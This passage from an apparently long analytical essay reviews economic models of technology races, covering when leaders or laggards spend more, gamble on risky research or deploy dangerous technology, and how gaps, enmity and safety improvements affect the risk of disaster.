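| 1 | 0.090 | 0.315 | 0.405 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.361 | 0.408 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 15% |

The laggard now works harder than the leader. Total spending falls at first because the leader cuts back by more than the laggard adds. Once the leader has almost stopped spending, it has little left to cut, and the laggard's growing effort pushes the total back up.

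The laggard tries harder as its chances get worse. Doraszelski's explanation is that the race will probably be over soon, so the laggard does not expect to keep up its high spending for long. Total spending over the race can therefore fall even when spending per year rises. Between the first and last rows of the table, the expected length of the race drops from 0.72 years to 0.16, and expected spending over the whole race drops from 0.35 to 0.07.

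In the full model, where effort also builds knowledge, Doraszelski has to solve for the equilibrium numerically. He tries 1,458 combinations of parameters and sets aside the few that give unreliable solutions. When a firm's hazard rate rises in proportion to its knowledge, the laggard always outspends the leader. In that case, for a given amount of combined knowledge, total spending is highest when one firm has as much of it as possible. The same is true in the simplified race, where the firms spend a total of 0.319 a year with one unit of knowledge each and 0.408 when one has two units and the other has none.

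The results are less clear when each extra unit of knowledge is more useful than the last. The laggard may then hold back until it has enough knowledge to make a serious attempt. In this case, the laggard outspends the leader at every level of knowledge for only 13% of the combinations, and total spending is highest at parity for 74%.

A laggard that works harder than the leader is usually still less likely to win. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that firms hold in the long run, and the laggard starts with none. The leader eases off because it loses little by doing so, and the laggard outspends it throughout. The laggard narrows the gap but wins only about 28% of the time.

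The result also depends on the assumption that knowledge and effort add together. A leader in this model could stop work and still make the discovery from what it already knows. If knowledge instead multiplied the value of current work, a leader that stopped would have no chance of making the discovery, and each hour of its research would be worth more than an hour of the laggard's. Doraszelski acknowledges that this would shift the pattern back towards leaders working harder. Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, also finds that the pattern depends on how knowledge is modelled. In a race where firms innovate step by step, the leader's effort rises with the gap when knowledge does not accumulate and falls when it does.

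Doraszelski thinks the evidence from industry supports the view that laggards fight back, though he describes the research as sparse. He cites the race to sequence the human genome, in which Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998. The project then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and Celera, which had started far behind, finished a draft in 2000. Celera is a good example of a laggard catching up, but the project, as leader, sped up when its rival closed in, which Harris and Vickers would also predict. Doraszelski also cites studies by Tarun Khanna on high-end computers and Josh Lerner on disk drives, which both find that firms behind the frontier try to catch up. However, firms in those industries bring out one product after another, so their contests have no obvious end.

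### Races without a finish line

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race between two firms that innovate repeatedly. The state of the race is the difference between the number of innovations each has made. Hörner looks for Markov perfect equilibria, so each firm's effort depends only on that difference.

Competition in this race is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to secure a lasting lead. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to avoid falling too far back to catch up. When the firms are level, less may be at stake in the next innovation, because whoever misses it will have time to recover.

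Removing the fixed number of stages does not produce this pattern on its own. If the lottery race continues until one racer is two wins ahead, the racers together spend 0.36 on a stage when they are level and 0.15 when one leads by a win, so spending still falls as the gap widens.

In the lottery, total spending on a stage is AB/(A + B), which is always less than the smaller of the stakes A and B. At one win to none in the best-of-three race, the laggard's stake is only 0.25, so the total cannot reach the 0.328 that the racers spend at the start, however large the leader's stake is. Total spending can peak at a gap only if something gives the laggard a lot to gain or lose there and raises the stakes more at that gap than at a tie. The fear of being left behind for good can do this. In Doraszelski's model, the laggard instead keeps up its effort because money spent now can still win the whole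 prize at once.

Predictions for endless races are also fragile. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, a laboratory study, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) note that small changes in the parameters determine whether theory predicts lasting competition or an entrenched leader. The pattern may change again if a laggard can switch to riskier research, as in *Two Ways to the Top*.

### From effort to danger

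Effort in these models is money, and spending more can make a laboratory faster without making it less safe. A laboratory that hires more staff or buys more equipment is pushing harder, but it may be testing its work at least as carefully as before. The best-of-three race therefore doesn't directly show that leaders are more dangerous than laggards, or that a wider gap makes both safer.

Even if racers can speed up only by skipping precautions, the spending figures do not apply, because the racers are risking disaster rather than spending on research. A racer that spends 0.05 on research loses 0.05, whether it is ahead or behind. In a disaster, as in the one-shot races, a racer loses whatever its position is worth. At one win to none, the leader's position is worth 0.672 and the laggard's is worth 0.016, so an extra 10 percentage points of disaster risk would mean an expected loss of 0.067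 for the leader and less than 0.002 for the laggard.

This difference is large enough to reverse the result. In a second version of the best-of-three race, effort is the share of precautions that a racer skips, and skipping them costs no money. A racer's chance of winning a stage is still its share of the total effort. A racer that skips a share x of precautions in a stage causes a disaster with probability x. A disaster ends the race and leaves both racers with nothing, which is no worse than losing, so enmity is 1.

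When each racer has one win, both skip a third of their precautions. The stage then has a 44% chance of ending without a disaster, and each racer has an even chance of winning if it does, so each has an expected payoff of 0.22. If one racer skipped half instead, its chance of winning a disaster-free stage would rise to 60%, but the greater risk of disaster would lower its expected payoff to 0.20.

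When the leader has one win and the laggard has none, the leader skips 25% of its precautions and the laggard skips 31%. The laggard spent a third as much as the leader when effort cost money, but here it takes more risk, as it did in the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues. If there is no disaster, the laggard is also slightly more likely than the leader to win the stage. The laggard still skips more precautions if only the winner of a stage can cause a disaster in it, at 32% compared with the leader's 27%.

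A best-of-five race makes it possible to compare two gaps after the same number of stages. After two stages, the score is either one win each or two wins to none:

| | Score 1–1 | Score 2–0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort costs money** | | |
| Leader's spending on the next stage | 0.164 | 0.014 |
| Laggard's spending on the next stage | 0.164 | 0.001 |
| Total spending over the rest of the race | 0.64 | 0.03 |
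| **Effort means skipped precautions** | | |
| Leader's share of precautions skipped | 24% | 22% |
| Laggard's share of precautions skipped | 24% | 30% |
| Chance of disaster in the next stage | 43% | 46% |
| Disaster risk over the rest of the race | 80% | 66% |

When competitors push harder by spending money, a lead of two wins almost ends the contest. The laggard has little hope of winning, so it saves its money, and the leader can relax. When they push harder by skipping precautions, the laggard has just as little hope but would save nothing by being more careful. It keeps cutting corners, and the next stage is slightly more dangerous than it would be at a tie.

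Disaster risk over the rest of the race is still lower at the wider gap, because the leader needs only one more win and the race will probably end sooner. But it falls only from 80% to 66%, while spending in the other version falls by about 95%. The risk percentages are far too high to describe any real race, since the racers have no other way to compete and no reason to fear disaster more than defeat. The comparison between the columns is more informative, and suggests that a gap does much more to discourage a laggard from spending than from taking risks with everyone's safety.

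Real racers usually gain speed both by spending more money and by cutting precautions, and the balance between the two affects whether a lead can make the race safe. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the laggard quits because staying in is expensive, and once it has quit, it cannot cause a disaster or put pressure on the leader. A firm running out of its investors' money may do the same. A state programme whose budget will be spent regardless saves little by quitting, so it may have more reason to keep racing and cut its precautions.

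## Gambling on a breakthrough when behind or ahead

A laboratory chooses how predictable its progress will be, as well as how hard to push. It can extend a method that reliably brings small improvements, or spend the same time and money on an untested idea that might put it years ahead or turn out to be useless. Economists say the second project has a higher variance, meaning that its possible results are more spread out around their average. In models of variance, each racer decides how much luck to add, whereas the one-shot models treated luck as a fixed feature of the race.

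The usual prediction comes from sport, where a losing team takes chances near the end and a winning team protects its lead. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which firms in an endless race behave this way. *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models players who can change the variance of the gap but not its average movement. It proves that patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. It also gives a condition under which both take risks. The sporting prediction is therefore most reliable when the gap is wide.

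### One round left

Suppose two racers have one round left. Whoever is ahead afterwards wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Each racer can stay where it is or take a bet that moves it 2 steps forward or 2 steps back with equal probability. The racers choose at the same time, and the outcomes of their bets are independent.

When the racers are tied, each has an even chance of winning whether neither, one or both of them bet. Betting gains them nothing, so even a tiny chance that a bet causes a disaster is enough to stop both from betting.

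At a lead of 1, the leader's chance of winning depends on both choices:

| | Laggard holds steady | Laggard bets |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds steady** | 100% | 50% |
| **Leader bets** | 50% | 75% |

If both hold steady, the laggard is sure to lose, so it should bet. The leader should then bet too, because half the time the two bets have the same result, which leaves its lead intact. But if the leader bets, the laggard does better by holding steady and hoping the leader's bet fails. The leader should then hold steady as well, which brings them back where they began.

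The only equilibrium is for each racer to choose at random, betting two-thirds of the time. The laggard then wins a third of the time whether or not it bets, and the leader wins two-thirds of the time whether or not it bets, so neither can gain by changing its strategy.

At a lead of 3, a successful bet still leaves the laggard one step behind. The leader can win for certain by holding steady, and the laggard has no reason to bet if a disaster would be even slightly worse for it than losing.

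Gambling therefore rises and then falls as the gap widens. If each bet has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and enmity is 0.8, the disaster risk follows the same pattern:

| Capability gap | How often the leader bets | How often the laggard bets | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never | 0% |
| 1 | 61% | 81% | 14% |
| 2 | Never | Always | 10% |
| 3 | Never | Never | 0% |

(At a gap of 2, a successful bet only gets the laggard a coin toss, which is worth the danger for the laggard but not worth a second bet from the leader.)

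If bets were more dangerous, the leader would cut back first, because it has more to lose. At a gap of 1, the leader stops betting altogether once a bet's chance of disaster passes 25%. Above that level, the laggard bets every time until the chance of disaster reaches 67%.

### Which bets tempt the leader

The leader's willingness to gamble depends heavily on the kind of bet. In the next table, the lead stays at 1 and there is no danger of disaster. A "shared" bet succeeds or fails for both racers together, as when two laboratories try the same idea.

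| Type of bet | Leader bets | Laggard bets | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2 steps either way at even odds | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Independent, bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 2 | 0% | 100% | 69% |
| Independent, 20% chance of gaining 8 steps, otherwise lose 2 | 24% | 95% | 81% |
| Independent, 80% chance of gaining 2 steps, otherwise lose 8 | 95% | 24% | 81% |
| Shared, 2 steps either way at even odds | 50% | 50% | 75% |
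| Shared, 2 steps either way with a 60% chance of success | 60% | 40% | 76% |

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, model fund managers who compete to finish the year on top. They prove that with two managers, the leader always avoids risk if the possible results are symmetrical and cluster around the average, as they do in a bell-shaped bet. This matches the sporting prediction. Any risk the leader takes only makes the final gap harder to predict, which helps the manager who is behind. A bet of exactly 2 steps either way differs because its results do not cluster in the middle and a second bet often cancels the first.

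With the bell-shaped bet, the laggard always has some chance of catching up, so it would gamble at any gap if betting carried no danger. When enmity is 0.8 and a bet carries a 10% chance of disaster, the laggard stops gambling once it is about 3.8 steps behind. The disaster risk is then zero at a tie, 10% at gaps of up to about 3.8 steps, and zero again at wider gaps. This non-monotonic pattern can occur even if the leader never gambles.

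Long shots also appeal mainly to the laggard. When a bet has a 20% chance of gaining 8 steps, the laggard nearly always takes it, and the leader usually doesn't need to bet in response. When a bet has an 80% chance of a small gain and a 20% chance of a large loss, the leader bets more often than the laggard. If only the laggard bet, it would probably take the lead, so the leader nearly always bets to prevent this, and the laggard then has little to gain from betting. With a 10% chance of disaster added to each bet, the leader still bets 91% of the time and the laggard 39%.

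The leader can also gamble more when both racers have access to the same favourable bet. According to Chen and colleagues, *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments* (Taylor, 2003) reaches this result for two managers who choose between a risky and a riskless investment. In the similar game in the last row of the table, the laggard can pass the leader only by choosing differently, while the leader wants to match the laggard's choice. The bet is more likely to succeed than fail, so a laggard that took it alone would be a serious threat, and the leader therefore has to take it more often than not.

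In *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, Basak and Makarov (2010) give another reason for leaders to gamble. In their model, many portfolio managers earn a reward for beating the industry average, and the reward grows faster the further ahead they finish. They therefore want results that differ as much as possible from the average. A 20% rise or fall moves a portfolio worth 1.2 by 0.24 and one worth 0.9 by only 0.18, so the same stock produces a larger swing for managers who are ahead. Those managers buy the stock, while managers who are behind hold bonds to set their results apart. A similar effect could appear in a technology race if a breakthrough multiplied a laboratory's existing capability, but not if it added the same amount for every laboratory.

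Adding a third racer can give the leader a reason to gamble, even when the outcomes of bets follow a bell curve. If a leader is barely ahead of two rivals that gamble, it wins only about a quarter of the time by holding steady, because both rivals' bets have to go badly. Gambling too raises its chance to about a third. Chen and colleagues prove that the leader should stop gambling only when its lead passes a threshold, which rises with the number of rivals. For two rivals that are level with each other, the formulas give a threshold of roughly half the standard deviation of a bet. Earlier in the contest, all the managers take as much risk as they can, because whoever gets ahead can then protect the lead.

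### Copying the laggard

A leader has less to fear from the laggard's breakthrough if it can use the same idea. In the first example, let s be the chance that both bets have the same result. At a lead of 1, each racer gambles with probability 1/(1 + s). When s is 0.5, the bets are independent and each racer gambles two-thirds of the time, as before. When s is 1, each gambles half the time. When s is 0, one bet succeeds exactly when the other fails, and both racers always gamble. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, also find that gambling depends on both the correlation between bets and the size of the lead.

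*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) applies the idea to research. Two firms have fixed budgets and choose between two research paths, each of which may take a firm up one step. If they choose the same path, they succeed or fail together. In Cabral's example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor, and if both test the same ceramic, it works for both or for neither. The leader wants to copy the laggard, and the laggard wants to choose a different path.

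For example, suppose the laggard is one step behind in the last round, and the two paths succeed 60% and 50% of the time. If both firms take the better path, the laggard cannot catch up. If the leader takes the better path and the laggard the worse one, the laggard catches up 20% of the time. In equilibrium, the leader takes the better path 60% of the time and the laggard only 40%. The laggard accepts slower average progress for a chance to catch up, so the gap tends to grow.

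In Cabral's longer race, this holds when the leader is far enough ahead and one path is only slightly better. If one path is much better, both firms take it. Cabral compares the two-firm race to match racing in sailing, where the boat in front covers its rival by copying its moves. A leader with several boats behind it can't cover them all.

Cabral also suspects that a leader would gain a further advantage from seeing the laggard's choice first. This is true in the example with shared bets of 2 steps, where the leader can copy any bet and keep its lead. The laggard may as well hold steady, which makes the race safer. But if the bets are independent, the leader can't copy the laggard's bet, and seeing it first can make the race more dangerous. The laggard bets, and the leader then bets too, which raises the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. If each bet has a 10% chance of disaster,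 the total risk is 19%, compared with 14% when they choose at the same time.

### More time and larger jumps

A laggard that is 3 steps behind with one round left cannot win. With two rounds left, a successful bet puts it within 1 step, from which it can still win a third of the time if bets carry no danger. Its overall chance of winning is one in six, so it bets while the leader holds steady. A laggard that is 1 or 2 steps behind gains nothing by betting early, since it can wait for the last round.

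More time therefore makes gambling worthwhile at wider gaps. If each bet has a 10% chance of disaster and enmity is 0.8, the disaster risk at a gap of 3 is zero with one round left but 16% with two. Larger jumps have a similar effect. If a bet moves a racer 4 steps instead of 2, both racers gamble at a gap of 3, just as they did at a gap of 1.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies a race with no fixed deadline. Each racer pays a constant cost and can quit at any time. The leader finishes at a constant hazard rate, and the follower cannot finish until it takes the lead. Each chooses between steady progress and a risky path that may be faster or slower on average.

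In equilibrium, the laggard takes the risky path for as long as it stays in the race, even if that path is slower on average, and quits once it is too far behind. If it worked steadily instead, the leader could do the same and keep the gap fixed, and the laggard would be spending money on a race it was going to lose.

Suppose that steady work covers 1 unit a year, the leader has a finishing rate of 0.2 per year, the prize is worth ten years of costs and the interest rate is 5%. The risky path has the same average speed, but its yearly progress has a standard deviation of 1 unit. Liu's equations imply that the laggard keeps gambling until it is 1.2 units behind. If the prize is twice as large, the laggard continues until it is 2 units behind. If the risky path becomes almost as predictable as steady work, the laggard quits almost as soon as it falls behind, as in the preemption model of Fudenberg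 and colleagues.

Whether the leader gambles depends on the average speed of the risky path. With the original prize, the leader takes that path only if it is faster than steady work, and always does so if it is at least 17% faster. If the advantage is smaller than that, the leader gambles only when the laggard is close to quitting, because one more gain could drive the laggard out. In that case, both racers gamble when the gap is wide, just before the competition ends. However, Liu's model doesn't include disasters, and a leader that feared one might prefer to wait for the laggard to quit.

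A wide gap can also lead the laggard to gamble by making ordinary progress expensive. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a standard technology costs a firm more the further the firm is behind, while a "crazy" technology succeeds less often but costs the same at any gap. The laggard switches to the crazy technology once the gap is wide enough.

### Gambling to avoid hard work

Taking more risk can also reduce how hard the racers work. In *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, Kräkel and Sliwka (2004) use this to explain why a favourite might choose as much risk as an underdog. In their model, two players choose high or low risk and then decide how hard to work. More risk lowers the favourite's chance of winning, but if the players are similar, it also makes hard work less likely to decide the result, so both work less.

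Suppose the favourite has an ability advantage of 0.5, winning is worth 5 more than losing, and an effort of x costs x²/2. Each player chooses whether its luck has a standard deviation of 1 or 2, and the underdog has chosen 2. If the favourite chooses 1, it wins 58.8% of the time and its effort costs 0.38. If it chooses 2, it wins 57.0% of the time and its effort costs 0.24. The extra risk lowers its expected winnings by about 0.09 but lowers its effort cost by 0.14, so the favourite gambles too.

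At an ability gap of 3, the favourite chooses low risk because if luck mattered more, the underdog would have a reason to try harder and the favourite would have to respond. In Kräkel and Sliwka's model, a favourite sometimes matches the underdog's risk but never takes more.

Players respond to the gap they believe exists, even if that belief is wrong. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) considers two equally able players who would both choose high risk if they judged their abilities correctly. If each wrongly thinks it is the favourite, both may choose lower risk to protect their supposed advantage.

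### When an uncertain project is also dangerous

A project can have unpredictable results without being dangerous. For example, a laboratory that tries a new algorithm on a small model may waste a year without putting anyone at risk. A company can also make predictable progress while endangering its customers, if it sells a familiar product with a known fault.

Racers can become more careful when chance plays a larger part in who wins, as equal racers do in the one-shot model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Two close rivals who both switch to less predictable research could become safer for the same reason, provided the research itself is no more dangerous.

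The earlier example assumed that betting was dangerous and holding steady was not. Sometimes the steady option is the dangerous one. Two laboratories might be making reliable progress by enlarging a system that they do not understand, with the option of switching to a safer design that may or may not work. The table compares the two cases, again with one round left, bets of 2 steps, enmity at 0.8 and a 10% chance of disaster for each racer that takes the dangerous option:

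| Capability gap | Disaster risk if betting is dangerous | Disaster risk if steady work is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

At a tie, both racers choose the safer design in either case, because betting doesn't change their chances of winning. At a gap of 3, the laggard switches to the safer design but the leader keeps the dangerous one. If the leader switched, it would lose a quarter of the time, and it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to that. The leader is then the only source of danger, even though its progress is more predictable than the laggard's. At a gap of 5, the leader can switch without any chance of losing, so it does, and the risk of disaster disappears.

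Uncertain projects are most likely to be dangerous when the racers also know little about how they might fail. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites Geist and Lohn's argument that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes a new capability possible. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during this "break-in period" but should become less common with experience. Success can therefore create danger, since a failed experiment may never reach this period. A laggard that leapfrogs its rival may be only slightly ahead, as in the example where a successful bet turns a one-step deficit into a one-step lead. If it takes time to test the new technology before using it, it may fall behind again.

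## The laggard that deploys before it understands the technology

A laggard can sometimes threaten the leader without a breakthrough, by deploying a crude version of the technology that it already has. If it waits, it may learn how to use the technology safely, but the leader may win in the meantime. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues model this decision and find that a race with a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. In their model, knowledge arrives by chance, whatever the racers do, and each racer chooses only when to deploy and how ambitious a version to deploy.

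### How the race works

Two states each start with knowledge of the technology at level 1, 2 or 3. In each period, they see both levels and decide at the same time whether to deploy. A state can deploy any version up to its own level, so a state at level 2 can deploy a level-2 version, a less powerful level-1 version, or nothing. If the race continues, each state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α before the next period, so the laggard can catch up with the leader or even overtake it.

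Deployment means the whole attempt to gain a strategic advantage, including building the technology and using it. For example, a state might mass-produce autonomous drones and threaten its rival with them. The attempt could fail because the drones don't work or because the rival refuses to back down.

At levels 1 and 2, an attempt can end in three ways:

- It causes a disaster with probability δ0 if the state deploys the most powerful version it can (full deployment), or with a smaller probability δ1 if it deploys a version one level lower (partial deployment).
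- Nothing happens, with probability σ1 for a level-1 version and a smaller probability σ2 for a level-2 version.
- Otherwise, the state wins.

Level-1 technology is therefore more dangerous when a state at level 1 deploys it than when a state at level 2 does, because the level-2 state understands it better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it cannot cause a disaster and wins as soon as it gets a chance to deploy.

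If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first. The other gets its turn only if nothing happens. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides the order.

A state gets 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where enmity, e, is less than 1. These are the Armstrong model's payoffs minus 1. Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same rule. If there are several, they report the one with the lowest disaster risk.

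### Why a losing laggard deploys

For a chart of when gaps are dangerous, Stafford and colleagues set δ0 at 0.11, δ1 at 0.01, σ2 at 0.75 and α at 0.01. Suppose also that enmity is 0.95 and that a level-1 attempt ends the race 14% of the time (so 1 − σ1 = 0.14). What happens in that 14% depends on who makes the attempt:

| Result of one level-1 attempt | Laggard, at level 1 | State at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
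| Disaster | 11% | 1% |
| Win | 3% | 13% |
| Nothing | 86% | 86% |

The laggard can do slightly better by deploying, even though its attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. Suppose it is sure to lose if it does nothing, and losing has a payoff of −0.95. A single attempt leads to a disaster (−1) with probability 0.11, a win (0) with probability 0.03 and a loss (−0.95) with probability 0.86, for an average payoff of −0.927.

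In general, a laggard that is sure to lose gains by deploying when

e(1 − σ1) > δ0.

The left side is the chance that the attempt ends the race, multiplied by the loss the laggard avoids if it does. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. In the example, the left side is 0.133 and the right side is 0.11.

Rearranged, the condition is that the laggard's chance of winning, multiplied by its enmity e, must exceed δ0(1 − e). The right side contains 1 − e because a disaster would leave the laggard only that much worse off than the defeat it already expects. With δ0 at 0.11, the laggard needs an 11% chance of winning for the attempt to be worthwhile at an enmity of 0.5, 2.75% at 0.8, and only about 0.6% at 0.95. Its recklessness therefore comes more from how much it hates losing than from its chance of winning.

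In the full race, the laggard is not quite sure to lose, since it may catch up, and the leader may cause a disaster even if the laggard waits. These considerations pull in opposite directions and nearly cancel out here. The equations give the following chances for the race as a whole:

| Final result | Gap, if the laggard waited | Gap, with the laggard deploying | Tie at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
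| Disaster | 6.7% | 40.7% | 6.8% |
| Leader wins | 90.7% | 47.9% | 46.6% for each state |
| Laggard wins | 2.5% | 11.4% | |

The middle column shows the equilibrium. Deploying raises the laggard's chance of winning by about 9 percentage points and the disaster risk by 34. If the laggard catches up, it still deploys the level-1 version, but by then it knows how to do so with a 1% risk per attempt, and the disaster risk falls to 6.8%.

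The leader's expected payoff is −0.52 with the gap and −0.51 at a tie, so it would be slightly better off if the laggard caught up. (This is one reason a leader might consider sharing technology with a rival.)

The reckless laggard in the Armstrong model never gets to deploy. In this race, a laggard can make its own attempt while it is still behind, so its recklessness can directly cause a disaster.

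### When a gap is riskier than a tie

Stafford and colleagues compare a gap, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, with a tie at level 2. Their main result depends on the value of e(1 − σ1) and a threshold, τ:

- If e(1 − σ1) is above τ, the gap is riskier.
- If it is between 2δ1 and τ, the tie is riskier.
- If it is 2δ1 or less, there is no risk in either case, because both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology.

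The lower limit comes from two tied states that are both waiting. Each expects to win half the time, so its expected payoff is −e/2. A partial deployment removes that expected loss with probability 1 − σ1 but adds δ1 in disaster risk. It is worthwhile only if (1 − σ1) × e/2 > δ1, or e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1.

The upper threshold is roughly where the laggard starts to deploy. Stafford and colleagues prove that it lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, which are 0.02 and 0.15 in the example. That is a wide range. Solving the example puts the change at an enmity of about 0.79, where e(1 − σ1) is 0.11:

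| Enmity | e(1 − σ1) | Leader's choice in the gap | Laggard's choice in the gap | Disaster risk, gap | Disaster risk, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | Waits | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | Deploys partially | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.133 | Deploys partially | Deploys | 40.7% | 6.8% |

For most values of enmity in this example, the tie is riskier, but only by about 0.03 of a percentage point before rounding. When the gap is riskier, it is riskier by 34 points. The jump is sudden because a laggard at level 1 has no cautious way to deploy, so it either takes an 11% risk or does nothing.

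The proof requires δ1 to be low, δ0 to be intermediate, and progress to be either slow enough or fast enough. If δ0 were too high, even a desperate laggard would wait. If it were too low, tied states would also deploy fully, so catching up would no longer make the laggard careful in the same way. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Stafford and colleagues also find that a tie is safer when δ1 is so high that tied states do not deploy at all, provided the laggard would still deploy in the gap.

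A laggard does no harm while it is behind if its technology is too weak to be worth using. If deploying the level-1 version ends the race only 11.2% of the time and still has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, the laggard has a 0.2% chance of winning by deploying it. The laggard therefore waits, even at an enmity of 0.95. The disaster risk with the gap is then about 8%, which comes entirely from the leader's partial deployments and from what happens if the laggard catches up.

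Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck avoid cheating if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. The ones in between know they can still win, but only by cutting corners. The analogy describes a non-monotonic effect well, but the basic model does not quite show one runner falling further and further behind, because the only gap that matters in it is between levels 1 and 2. A state at level 3 wins at once. The hopeless laggard and the dangerous one are both one level behind, and differ in how well level-1 technology works.

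The distinction affects what advice a government could draw from the result. If a rival is one level behind and desperate, helping it catch up would make it more careful. Helping the leader extend its lead might also reduce the risk, if the laggard then gave up. Stafford and colleagues raise both possibilities for countries watching a race between the United States and China, but warn against treating either as the best option. Reducing enmity is safer advice, because in their model it never raises the lowest disaster risk the states can reach.

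### Leaders that deploy to get in first

A reckless laggard can also change what the leader does. Another set of values from the paper shows this more clearly because its level-2 technology is very effective (σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05, α = 0.25, enmity = 0.3). Suppose full deployment carries a 16% risk of disaster.

If the laggard were going to wait, the leader would use the level-1 version, with its 5% risk. But the laggard deploys, and if the leader also used level-1 technology, the laggard would get to make its attempt 75% of the time, either because it won the coin toss or because the leader's attempt failed to end the race. The leader can reduce this to 5% by using its level-2 version, which always goes first and rarely fails to end the race, so it accepts that version's 16% risk.

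This pre-emption makes the leader more dangerous but doesn't necessarily make the race more dangerous. The disaster risk would be 9% if the laggard waited and the leader deployed partially, and 19% if the laggard deployed and the leader still deployed only partially. It is 17% when the leader responds by deploying fully. Most of the extra danger comes from the laggard's willingness to deploy, and the leader's haste slightly reduces it by ending the race sooner.

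The leader wants to go first both to avoid losing and to avoid being caught in a disaster that its rival causes. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a preventive attack, where a state strikes because it expects its position to get worse. They add in a footnote that the motive exists even if going first doesn't block the rival's attempt in the same period, since winning now would still prevent the rival from causing a disaster later.

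Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared disaster does not deter deployment at all. In this model, the first state to deploy pays a cost I and gets a prize V with probability π. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

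The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. A state will deploy first for any prize above 12.5, even though its expected payoff is negative until the prize reaches 37.5. Doubling D to 200 raises the break-even prize to 62.5 but leaves the deployment threshold at 12.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

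A state that thinks its rival is less careful has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, then going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 0.05 × D, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The state therefore deploys sooner the more it fears a disaster. With D at 100, it will deploy for any prize above 6.25, and with D at 200, it will deploy for any prize at all.

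D cancels because Tan's comparison assumes that when a state holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster. If holding back instead gave both states time to learn, the chance of disaster would fall and D would no longer cancel. This happens in the race with knowledge levels, where fear of disaster restrains a laggard whenever enmity is low enough. Tan's result therefore applies best to the last moments of a race, when a rival is about to deploy.

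The saviour premium has a counterpart in the race with knowledge levels, where a leader using level-1 technology is safer than a laggard using the same technology. Both states know this in the model, but in practice each might believe that it is the careful one, and both would then have a reason to go first.

### How safer technology can lead to more disasters

People often respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman famously claimed in 1975 that drivers offset much of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Usually some of the benefit remains, but Stafford and colleagues find that in a race the added risk-taking can be large enough to make a disaster more likely than it was before the safety improvement.

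The next table keeps the values from the pre-emption example and changes only δ0, the risk of full deployment. The race starts with a gap.

| Risk of full deployment, δ0 | Leader's choice in the gap | Laggard's choice in the gap | Choice if tied at level 2 | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Waits | Waits | Partial | 4% |
| 0.18 | Partial | Waits | Full | 9% |
| 0.16 | Full | Deploys | Full | 17% |
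| 0.11 | Full | Deploys | Full | 12% |

When δ0 is 0.22, full deployment is so dangerous that neither state ever tries it. Reducing δ0 to 0.18 makes full deployment attractive to tied states. A tie is then more dangerous for the leader, so instead of waiting, it deploys partially while it is still ahead. At 0.16, full deployment becomes attractive to the laggard too, and the leader responds by deploying fully.

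When δ0 is below about 0.17, both states already deploy fully whenever they can. They can't take more risk, so lowering δ0 further reduces the disaster risk. But halving δ0 from 0.22 to 0.11 still triples the disaster risk overall. Even if δ0 fell almost to 0.05, which is the risk of partial deployment, the total disaster risk would still be about 5%.

A safety improvement is more likely to help bitter rivals than mild ones. If enmity is 0.6 instead of 0.3, both states already deploy fully when δ0 is 0.22, and the disaster risk is 24%. Halving δ0 then halves the risk to 12%. Even so, bitter rivals are never safer than mild ones. The highest disaster risk over all values of δ0 is about 18% when enmity is 0.3 and 33% when it is 0.6.

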